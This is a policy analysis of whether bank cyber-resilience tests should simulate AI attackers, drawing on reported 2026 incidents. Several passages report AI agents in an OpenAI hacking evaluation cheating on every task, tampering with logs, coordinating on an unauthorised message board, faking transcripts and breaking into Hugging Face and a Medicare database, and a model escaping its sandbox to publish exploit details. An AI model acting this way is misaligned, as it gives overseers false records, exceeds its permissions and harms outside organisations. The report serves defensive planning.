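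Adam Meyers, who oversees the CrowdStrike team that investigated, described the attacker as relatively unskilled. Asked what AI had enabled this person to do, Meyers replied, "All of it." But *AI gave the hacker the tools, weak security opened the door* (Moon, 2026) reports that Meyers also blamed "poor hygiene" in the systems the attacker entered. Several firms lost data through systems that served employees or loan brokers, not through their core banking platforms. Regulators found security deficiencies at 130 of the 555 financial firms they had reviewed by 8 October.

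This is the clearest public evidence of AI helping a novice attack a financial firm. The effect looks stronger than in RAND's trial, where AI made little clear difference to whether novices could finish an attack. The volunteers in that trial had 2025 models and no tool like ARTEX. But a single success can mislead, since nobody knows how many other novices used the same tool against a bank and failed.

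The scale of the Korean attacks is uncertain. By 14 October the Financial Services Commission, Korea's financial regulator, had linked attacks on 16 firms and the exposure of about 100,000 personal records to "suspected" AI agents (Park, 2026, *AI-driven cyberattacks hit 16 financial firms, expose 100,000 records*). The attacks spread to securities firms and insurers later that month (ETNews, 2026, *Cyberattacks Spread From Banks to Securities, Insurance and Crypto Firms*).

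By 5 November the regulator had counted 40 leaks at 37 firms, with more than 470,000 records exposed and about 1 billion won ($745,000) stolen. These figures, from The Korea Times' *Over 470,000 pieces of personal data leaked from 37 financial firms* (2026), cover every leak reported since 30 September, whether or not it involved AI. The thefts hit some smaller brokerages, insurers and online financial businesses, but their customers' money was safe.

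The regulator also gave conflicting accounts of the exposed data. In October it said the data included names and national identification numbers, but in November it said the leaks had included neither. If the November account is right, criminals would find it harder to impersonate the victims.

The reported harm was stolen data and fairly small sums of money, not long outages. The ransomware gang GUNRA caused more disruption in July 2025, a year before ARTEX existed, when its attack disrupted Seoul Guarantee Insurance for 64 hours. A disruption that long would have put a bank more than two days past an end-of-day impact tolerance.

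India's cyber-security agency, CERT-In, warned in November that attackers using AI had exploited trusted business processes to trigger unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms, according to The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026). CERT-In called these attacks AI-assisted, so they don't show that an AI agent can reach a payment platform by itself.

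There is little public evidence from outside these two countries. No clearing house, settlement system, or UK or EU bank appears to have confirmed an intrusion by an AI agent.

Attackers who don't use autonomous AI still do far more financial damage than those who do. CrowdStrike (2026) reported that North Korean groups stole billions of dollars in digital assets in 2025, partly by using AI to deceive people. It also found that "hands-on-keyboard" intrusions at financial institutions, in which an intruder operates inside the network instead of relying on automatic malware, rose 43% in two years. CrowdStrike sells protection against such intruders, but even if it exaggerated the thefts tenfold, they would still far exceed the $745,000 stolen in Korea.

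### An attack that nobody ordered

In July 2026, AI agents belonging to OpenAI broke into the model-sharing platform Hugging Face. OpenAI had been running them through ExploitGym, a test of hacking ability, and no malicious person told them to attack anyone. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) reports the findings of two METR staff members and a Redwood Research researcher who spent six days at OpenAI studying the incident.

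About 1,200 agents were supposed to work in isolation from one another. Within four hours they had developed a way to cheat on every task in the test. They then spent days trying to get the scoring system to accept their cheats, and tried to tamper with logs, according to a summary by Redwood researcher Greenblatt (2026). The agents coordinated this work on an unauthorised message board.

The agents exchanged more than 70,000 messages, and about 700 agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face, according to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*. The investigators concluded that the agents were mainly trying to learn how the scoring system worked, although early reports had suggested that they wanted to steal the answers to the test.

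One agent that came across the plan called it malicious and refused to take part, but hundreds of others went ahead. A bank could not count on agents refusing.

The investigators had much better evidence than a bank would have after an attack, including the agents' own reasoning. But OpenAI set the conditions of their access, which one reader called "extremely restrictive" in a comment on *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior* on the forum LessWrong. METR says OpenAI removed nothing important to the conclusions, except where the text notes otherwise.

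Hugging Face is not a financial firm, and the investigators focused on the agents' behaviour rather than the company's losses. The incident still matters to banks because the agents attacked an organisation that simply held something useful for their task.

In September Australian officials revealed that OpenAI agents had also hacked a database of Medicare, the public health insurance system, which holds personal data on most of the country's citizens. Smalley reported that OpenAI took several weeks to notify the government, and then did so through a generic public email address. OpenAI has since changed its procedures to notify victims quickly. When an agent escapes from a test, its developer may know about the attack long before the victim does, so a bank in Medicare's position could have spent those weeks assuming that its customer records were safe.

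METR has documented dozens more incidents of agents misbehaving across the major AI companies, according to The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations*. METR wants developers to log such incidents and let outsiders investigate the worst ones.

The table puts the best-documented cases in order of autonomy.

| Case | Who chose the targets | Who chose the steps | Were financial firms attacked? | Reported harm |
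|---|---|---|---|---|
| Espionage campaign, 2025 | People | Mostly the AI, with people making the main decisions | Yes, but it is unclear whether any attack on them succeeded | A handful of intrusions |
| South Korean firms, autumn 2026 | A person | Largely the AI tool, following written instructions | Yes | Stolen customer data |
| Hugging Face, July 2026 | The agents | The agents | No | Intrusion at an outside company |

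### How quickly attackers exploit flaws

People who argue that AI has already transformed attacks often cite the fall in the average time to exploit a software flaw, from 63 days in 2018 to about minus seven days. Analytics Drift attributes the later figure to a report by Mandiant, which Google owns.

An average can be negative because Mandiant counts from the day the software maker releases a patch. If attackers first use a flaw 40 days before the patch, the time to exploit is minus 40 days. Attackers can do this when they discover a flaw before its maker does. Security staff call such a flaw a "zero-day".

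The average time from patch to exploitation can be negative even when attackers exploit most flaws after a patch exists. Suppose they exploit three flaws, one 40 days before its patch and the others 9 and 10 days after theirs. The average is (−40 + 9 + 10) / 3, or minus seven days, yet a bank that patched within a week would have been safe from two of the three.

The average can also fall without attackers getting faster. For example, suppose attackers always exploit zero-days 40 days before the patch and all other flaws 20 days after it. The average is then 5 days after the patch if a quarter of the exploited flaws are zero-days, but 7 days before it if the share rises to 45%.

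Help Net Security's *Defenders must adapt to shrinking exploitation timelines* (2024) reports that Mandiant's average for the time attackers took to exploit a flaw fell from 32 days in 2021 and 2022 to five in 2023, partly because exploitation of zero-days had considerably outpaced exploitation of flaws with patches.

AI can explain only a small part of the long decline. The average fell by 70 days, from 63 to minus seven, and 58 days of that fall had happened by the end of 2023, before AI agents could carry out multi-stage attacks. AI may have contributed to the remaining 12-day fall, but the average can't show how much. The report's other figures run only to 2025, so it probably doesn't cover the much stronger models released since then.

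The dates are also uncertain. In an earlier analysis, Google Cloud noted that victims often don't disclose when an attack began, and that attackers may have used some flaws before anyone noticed. Better investigation could therefore lower the average by uncovering earlier attacks.

The time attackers take to exploit a flaw after its patch appears would be a more useful number for test designers, because a bank can act during that time. Its importance depends on how quickly the bank patches. Analytics Drift cites figures from the security company Edgescan showing that companies take 74 days on average to repair a serious flaw. At that pace, a company is exposed for about ten weeks whether attackers need five days or one. Faster attackers therefore mainly increase the risk for firms that already patch within a week.

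No patch exists for a zero-day, so a bank can only limit what an intruder reaches and try to notice the intrusion early.

### Why the record is incomplete

AI developers are among the best sources on criminal use of AI, but each sees only its own customers' activity. The attacker in Korea used models from three companies and software from a fourth, so no single developer's records would have shown the whole operation. If an attacker runs an open-weight model on a private machine, the model's developer can't see what the attacker does with it.

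That makes trends in one company's data hard to interpret. Mishcon de Reya's *Anthropic's first year of AI threat intelligence rewrites the attacker risk model* reports that the use of Claude to improve deceptive emails fell by 8.6%, and suggests that attackers had moved on to more serious uses. They might also have moved to another company's model. The law firm warns that Anthropic's data probably understates what the most capable attackers do.

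Victims also have reason to keep quiet, since customers may leave a bank that admits to a break-in. Korea's record may look worse than other countries' partly because its regulator published running totals, while a bank elsewhere can report an attack to its supervisor without the public hearing of it.

Official totals often leave out the role of AI. Computer Weekly reported that between January and May 2026 the NCSC handled 200 incidents affecting the UK's critical infrastructure, which includes finance, and the organisations that support it. The NCSC traced three-quarters of the past year's attacks on that infrastructure to hostile states. Neither figure shows how many attackers used AI or how much they relied on it.

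A victim may be unable to tell whether an AI agent or a person directed an attack, because its logs seldom show who or what chose each action. Speed is a clue, but ordinary scripts are also fast, and an agent that deliberately works slowly could pass for a person.

Investigators often can't even establish who attacked. Korean financial firms have reported 18 suspected overseas attacks since 2024, and the attackers remain unidentified in 16 of them, according to The Korea Times' *Attackers unidentified in most hacking attacks on financial firms* (2026). CrowdStrike could describe the AI's role in the autumn attacks only because the attacker had carelessly left session records on an open server.

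Records from the attacking side aren't always reliable either. In the Hugging Face case, the investigators worked inside the company that owned the agents, and 7% of the transcripts they examined were faked.

In November someone also broke into a website of Korea's Financial Security Institute, which assesses the security of banks and insurers. The intruder may have taken information that firms had submitted about their defences, according to The Korea Times' *Financial Security Institute reports data leak following hacking attack* (2026). No public evidence connects this break-in to the AI attacks on banks, despite the similar timing.

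Such guesses can make AI attacks look more common than they are. A victim may prefer blaming a sophisticated AI to admitting that it left a server unpatched, and security companies can charge more for protection against a new threat. President Lee Jae Myung said in October that there were signs of AI agents in at least some of the Korean attacks, a weaker claim than headlines that called the breaches at all 16 firms "AI-driven". The number of "AI-assisted" attacks will also rise as ordinary criminals start to use AI for routine programming, even if the attacks stay the same.

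## Whether an AI attacker would expose failures that current scenarios miss

Although AI attackers exist, adding one to a bank's tests is worth the cost only if it finds weaknesses that the existing scenarios would miss. If an AI agent reaches the payment platform with a password from a shared folder, the bank learns little, because testers posing as a ransomware gang would probably have found the same file. The bank learns more if the agent reaches the platform before anyone looks at the first alarm.

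An AI attacker could differ from a human one in five ways that matter to a test. The table lists each difference with the exercise most likely to detect it.

| Trait | What might fail | Exercise that would show it | Could a scenario without AI show it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed | The attack finishes before staff contain it | Live test | Mostly, if testers rehearse a route and repeat it quickly |
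| Simultaneity | Firms all need the same supplier or backup route | Sector-wide stress test or crisis simulation | Yes, if enough firms fail together |
| Persistence | The attacker wears out analysts or reinfects restored systems | Live test; the firm's own recovery test | Yes, but designers have to ask for it |
| Adaptation | The attacker changes course faster than managers can decide | Live test; crisis simulation with a responsive attacker | Partly |
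| No motive | Staff misjudge what the attacker will do next and whom to call | Crisis simulation | Hardly |

### Speed

Suppose, for illustration, that a bank needs three days to detect an intruder and one more to contain it. If an attacker needs ten days to reach the payment platform, the bank stops the attack with six days to spare, but an AI attacker that needs only 12 hours gets there 3.5 days before the bank can contain it.

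A live test at the slower pace would make the same defences look adequate and hide how much the bank has to change. Containment alone takes a day, so the bank would lose to the 12-hour attacker even if it detected the intrusion immediately. It has to cut the whole process from 96 hours to less than 12.

If the bank needs 20 hours to rebuild a locked payment platform from clean copies, that time is the same whether the attacker took ten days or 12 hours to lock it. Whether the attacker is an AI therefore matters more to tests of detection than to tests of recovery. A stress test that begins with the platform already down would not reveal the bank's slow detection.

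One exception is repeated reinfection. Suppose the attacker keeps a hidden account and locks the platform again two hours after each rebuild. By the time the bank finishes its third rebuild, 64 hours have passed and customers have had four hours of service. A recovery test designed as if the attacker had gone would not expose this failure.

Corrupted backups are another exception, though a fast attacker may do less harm. If the bank keeps two weeks of nightly copies, an intruder who quietly alters records for 20 days can spoil all of them. An attacker who finishes in 12 hours spoils one at most, unless it also breaks into the backup storage. A recovery test should therefore include bad backups whoever the attacker is. The Bank of England's 2022 stress test covered a similar problem, corrupted payment data.

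The 12-hour figure is plausible. GPT-6.2 Astra's median attack on AISI's hardest test network took 15.4 hours, although no security team was trying to stop it. The four-day response is harder to check because public figures for banks alone are scarce. Mandiant reports a median of 14 days before a victim notices an intruder, but that figure covers many industries.

*Artificial Intelligence and Cybersecurity in the Financial Sector*, an International Monetary Fund note (Adrian, Gaidosch and colleagues, 2026), cites CrowdStrike's figures on "breakout time", the time an intruder takes to move from the first compromised system to another. The average fell to 29 minutes in 2025, and in extreme cases it took seconds. Most of the attacks CrowdStrike detected used no malware and moved through authorised routes, so they could look much like ordinary staff activity.

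Breakout is only one stage of an attack, so these figures don't show that intruders reach payment systems in half an hour. They also weaken the case for a separate AI scenario, because CrowdStrike collected them before the strongest current models existed, and many of the intruders were presumably people using ordinary tools. A bank that takes four days to respond is too slow for fast human attackers too, and a ransomware scenario run at a realistic pace could reveal that.

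Supervisors could probably get better evidence from live tests they have already overseen. They could compare the testers' log with the defenders' records to work out how long each firm took to notice and contain the intrusion. Publishing the median times would help test designers more than another estimate of attackers' speed.

Evidence on how quickly banks patch is no better. Edgescan's average of 74 days to repair a serious flaw covers companies in general. The Next Web interpreted the ECB's position as meaning that monthly patching was no longer adequate and that banks should fix critical systems within days or hours, but this is a goal and doesn't show how quickly banks patch now.

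The ECB's action plans may fill part of the gap. Each bank's plan must include a timetable, according to A&O Shearman's *ECB requires significant institutions to address AI enabled cybersecurity threats*, so the ECB should know how quickly banks intend to improve, though not whether they have improved.

Patching is slow partly because firms have to do much more than write a fix. The Bank of England explained that they have to rule out false alarms, judge how serious a flaw is, find the affected systems, assign the work, fix the flaw, test the fix and install it safely. If each step took a day, an AI tool that wrote the fix in minutes would still leave the bank exposed for about six days. A firm can measure this delay with a drill, without a simulated attacker.

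To stop a 12-hour attack in time, a bank may have to let software disconnect suspicious systems without waiting for a manager. The European Systemic Risk Board described a trade-off between allowing intruders more time inside a bank's systems and accepting an automatic response that might interrupt the bank's own services. A fast live test could show whether the automatic response stops the intruder and whether it also stops payments, which a slow test could easily miss.

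Human testers can imitate some of this speed by finding a route slowly and then repeating it with prepared commands. But if the bank closes the account they are using, the commands stop working and they have to find another route. An AI agent might find one within minutes. On one difficult AISI task, GPT-5.5 was about 70 times as fast as a human expert was estimated to be, although few tasks are likely to show such a large gap.

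Nobody appears to have published a comparison of human testers and an AI agent against the same bank's defenders. Until someone does, it is reasonable to think that tests run at human speed can check a bank's response to a fast attack along a known route, but not to a fast attack that can change route.

### Several firms at once

Simultaneity makes the clearest difference to the results, and tests of single firms can't detect it. Imagine ten firms that each have a 5% chance of a serious breach in any year. If the breaches are independent, the chance that three or more firms suffer one in the same year is:

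1 − 0.95¹⁰ − (10 × 0.05 × 0.95⁹) − (45 × 0.05² × 0.95⁸) ≈ 1.2%

Now suppose all ten use the same remote-access program, and there is a 4% chance each year that attackers exploit a flaw in it and breach every firm. Each firm's total risk stays at 5% if its separate risk in the other 96% of years is about 1.04%. The chance of three or more breaches rises to 4.0%, almost all of it from the shared flaw.

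| In any year | Independent breaches | With the shared flaw |
|---|---|---|
| Chance that a particular firm suffers a breach | 5% | 5% |
| Average number of firms breached | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Chance of at least one breach | 40% | 14% |
| Chance of three or more | 1.2% | 4.0% |
| Chance that all ten suffer one | About 1 in 10 trillion | 4.0% |

Even a perfect test of each of the ten firms would find a 5% risk at every firm in both columns. The risk to the sector depends on whether the breaches happen together, which a test of one firm can't measure. Live tests are less precise than a perfect test because they show whether one team got in, not how often attackers would get in.

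The sector with the shared flaw would also look safer in most years, with no breaches in 86% of years compared with 60% for the other sector. A few years without breaches are therefore poor evidence that firms don't share a dangerous weakness.

A regulator could find some shared weaknesses by comparing firms' live-test reports. If testers entered four banks through the same program, the regulator would have good reason to ask who else used it. But comparing reports would not show what happens when ten banks call the same supplier for help on the same morning. Only an exercise that includes several banks, and preferably the supplier, can show that.

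The shared flaw exists without AI, but AI can give attackers time to exploit it at every firm. Suppose the ten firms install a patch one at a time, every two days from day 2 to day 20. Criminals who take until day 15 to write a working attack can hit only the three slowest firms. If AI helps them finish on day 1, all ten are exposed. They would still need enough people or agents to attack all ten, but AI makes that easier too.

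Adrian and colleagues likewise argue that the main danger to financial stability comes from AI increasing the scale of attacks across common technology, more than from new kinds of attack. The European Systemic Risk Board distinguishes independent attacks on many institutions, whose losses add up, from attacks that together impair the financial system itself. A sector-wide stress test is useful mainly for finding out when accumulating losses turn into systemic impairment.

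There is good evidence that firms share software and suppliers. In July 2024 a faulty update from CrowdStrike disabled computers around the world, with no attacker involved. The European Systemic Risk Board cites estimates that the outage cost the Fortune 500, America's largest companies by revenue, more than $5 billion. In its November 2026 *Financial Stability Review*, the ECB said that "heavy reliance on a small cluster of third-party providers" increases operational risk.

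Common software also appears to contain many flaws. By 22 May 2026, Anthropic had used Claude Mythos Preview to identify 23,019 possible flaws in open-source software, according to the Bank of England. It had reported 1,596 of them, across 281 projects, to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may be false alarms, and most may have nothing to do with banks. Still, a criminal with a similar model could find some of the same flaws before anyone fixes them.

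Regulators lack a complete map of the technology that financial firms depend on. DORA requires firms to keep a register of their technology suppliers, but some firms are exempt, and the European Systemic Risk Board warned that the registers may miss suppliers' own suppliers and open-source components. Two banks could list different software companies without knowing that both companies use the same code library.

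Not all systems are shared, and Adrian and colleagues note that AI is less effective against custom-built ones. A bank's old payment platform may therefore survive an attack that compromises the widely used program its staff use to log in from home. That might limit the damage, but it wouldn't help if the bank had to disconnect everything while it checked its systems.

The CrowdStrike failure also suggests that firms may not need an AI attacker to practise for simultaneous disruptions. A simulated cloud failure can test competition for the same backup supplier just as well. An AI attacker adds something only if it responds to what the firms do.

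The choice of participants matters as much as the cause. The Bank of England invites systemic firms to its stress tests in rotation. If ten firms rely on one recovery team and only four are in the exercise, those firms may conclude that the team can help all four. The organisers could correct for this by assuming the six absent firms have already asked for its help.

### Persistence and adaptation

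A persistent attacker can do harm even when nearly all its attempts fail. The BIS estimates that an attack with the cheapest AI models costs $50 to $100, so one attempt a day throughout a 12-week live test would cost $4,200 to $8,400. If, for illustration, an analyst needed three hours to investigate each attempt, the bank would spend 252 hours, more than six weeks of one person's time. However, attacks by such cheap models may be easy to block automatically.

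Tired analysts may begin to dismiss alarms. A live test could show this if the testers launched weak attacks for weeks and then a strong one. They could do so with ordinary scripts rather than an AI attacker. Current scenarios miss this weakness mainly because nobody asks red teams to waste the defenders' time.

Defenders may dismiss signs of a quiet intruder. In the European Systemic Risk Board's fictional spying scenario, large banks notice odd behaviour in their systems but generally attribute it to "system noise". A test of this would have to last long enough for defenders to see a few ambiguous signs and decide whether to investigate. Human spies can also wait for months, so the test would not need an AI attacker.

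It is less certain that AI agents can stay hidden for long. In July the Bank of England cited METR's finding from May that AI companies' own agents plausibly had the means to set up unauthorised copies of themselves, but could not do so robustly. The Bank inferred that the best models still struggled to work reliably, persistently and covertly in demanding conditions. Later that month, agents that had worked around their controls for days broke into Hugging Face. This weakens the inference about persistence, but the agents' behaviour on a test platform is poor evidence of how long they could hide from a bank.

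Human attackers also adapt. If a bank resets a stolen password, a skilled intruder will already have created another account. An AI attacker may adapt faster and at more firms. Over four days, a crisis committee that meets twice a day can make eight rounds of decisions, while an attacker that adapts every hour can change course 96 times.

A crisis simulation could reveal that mismatch if its organisers let the attacker respond between meetings. The bank might find that managers need to authorise some actions in advance, such as cutting off a supplier's access.

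The authorities' December 2026 exercise, which Business Quarter reported, could test for the same mismatch among regulators. For example, a regulator might approve a public statement that two banks are affected after the number has risen to five.

### Attackers without a motive

Choosing the attackers for a live test starts with harm that somebody might want to cause. An AI agent with no malicious human behind it may not target anything the bank considers valuable. It could enter a little-used research system because that system has spare computing power or holds a file that would help the agent finish its task. A live test focused on payments might never examine that system.

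Staff might also make the wrong decisions during an attack. They could wait for a ransom demand that never comes, or protect the accounts with the most money while the agent copies software. The fastest remedy may be to ask the company that runs the agent to switch it off. A bank that has rehearsed only for attacks by criminals may not know whom to call, or how to prove that the agent came from that company.

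A short crisis simulation could reveal these gaps at little cost, which is a strong argument for a scenario about AI itself. Other scenarios, such as a flood or a faulty update, can easily leave out malice, but a flood or a faulty update doesn't search the bank's network for a way to get further in.

Martin reported that evaluations at OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta and AISI had led advanced models to take unauthorised action against outside systems. Adrian and colleagues reported that, in an earlier controlled test, Claude Mythos Preview escaped from its restricted environment and, without being told to, published details of its exploit on public websites.

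The agent could also belong to the bank or one of its suppliers. The European Systemic Risk Board argued that firms need to know where they use AI, including in customer services, internal agents and connections to other companies. A bank without a list of these uses could spend hours looking for an outside intruder while its own software caused the damage. Asking staff to produce the list during a tabletop exercise would show whether the bank has one, without any attack.

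### Whether AI attackers are now plausible enough to test

An AI attacker might expose new failures and still be too speculative for a regulator's test. Live tests require stronger evidence for a scenario than the "severe but plausible" standard does, except for scenario-X. Whether current evidence supports including an AI attacker depends on how autonomous the attacker is.

| Degree of autonomy | Severe but plausible? | Enough evidence for an ordinary live-test scenario? |
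|---|---|---|
| AI speeds up parts of a person's attack | Yes | Yes |
| AI carries out most steps under a person's direction | Yes | Yes |
| AI chooses its own steps towards a person's goal | Yes | Borderline; an EU firm can use scenario-X |
| AI attacks with no malicious person behind it | Yes for a break-in; less clear for a long outage | The events are documented, but the rules require a motive |

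Criminals and spies who use AI for parts of their work are now ordinary attackers, so the first row is easy to settle. The attacks on South Korean financial firms settle the second, because they involved a person who wanted money, a tool that anyone could download and victims in the same industry. CBEST does not require an attacker to have hit the firm under test, so a provider could reasonably adapt this case to a UK bank.

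The scenario should adapt the result of the attack as well as the attacker. The Korean cases are good evidence for a scenario in which customer data is stolen, but not for one in which an AI agent stops a large bank's payments. A provider could still write the second scenario, with more ambitious flags, if it explained which steps came from the incidents and which it had added. The board could then judge the two parts separately.

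An attack by an AI agent that chooses its own steps now seems to meet the "severe but plausible" standard. Models have completed attacks on a well-protected test network with no planted route, and attackers have used agent tools against real organisations. The main thing still missing is evidence that an agent can defeat an alert security team at a large bank. That is a reason to run the test without assuming its result.

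The argument should not rest on laboratory results alone. Adrian and colleagues warn that models are becoming too capable for the benchmarks to measure well, so supervisors who rely on scores may underestimate important capabilities, including autonomy. Evidence from real incidents deserves more weight where it exists, even when investigators can reconstruct only part of what happened.

An attack with no malicious human behind it is plausible even to someone who accepts only threats already seen, because the Hugging Face case is among the best-documented examples of AI choosing both its target and its steps. But this kind of attack fits the live-test rules worst, since a provider can't give the agent a conventional motive. A crisis simulation avoids this difficulty, but its organisers would have to invent the severe disruption, because no escaped agent is known to have caused a long outage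 at a financial firm.

The borderline case in CBEST depends on how much proof of autonomy the regulator requires. Investigators can rarely establish how often a person stepped in during an attack, so a provider could almost never prove that nobody did. In its update of CBEST, the Bank of England could instead require evidence that attackers with a plausible interest in finance have tools able to choose and carry out several stages of an intrusion, which would be easier to prove. The autumn attacks would probably meet that standard.
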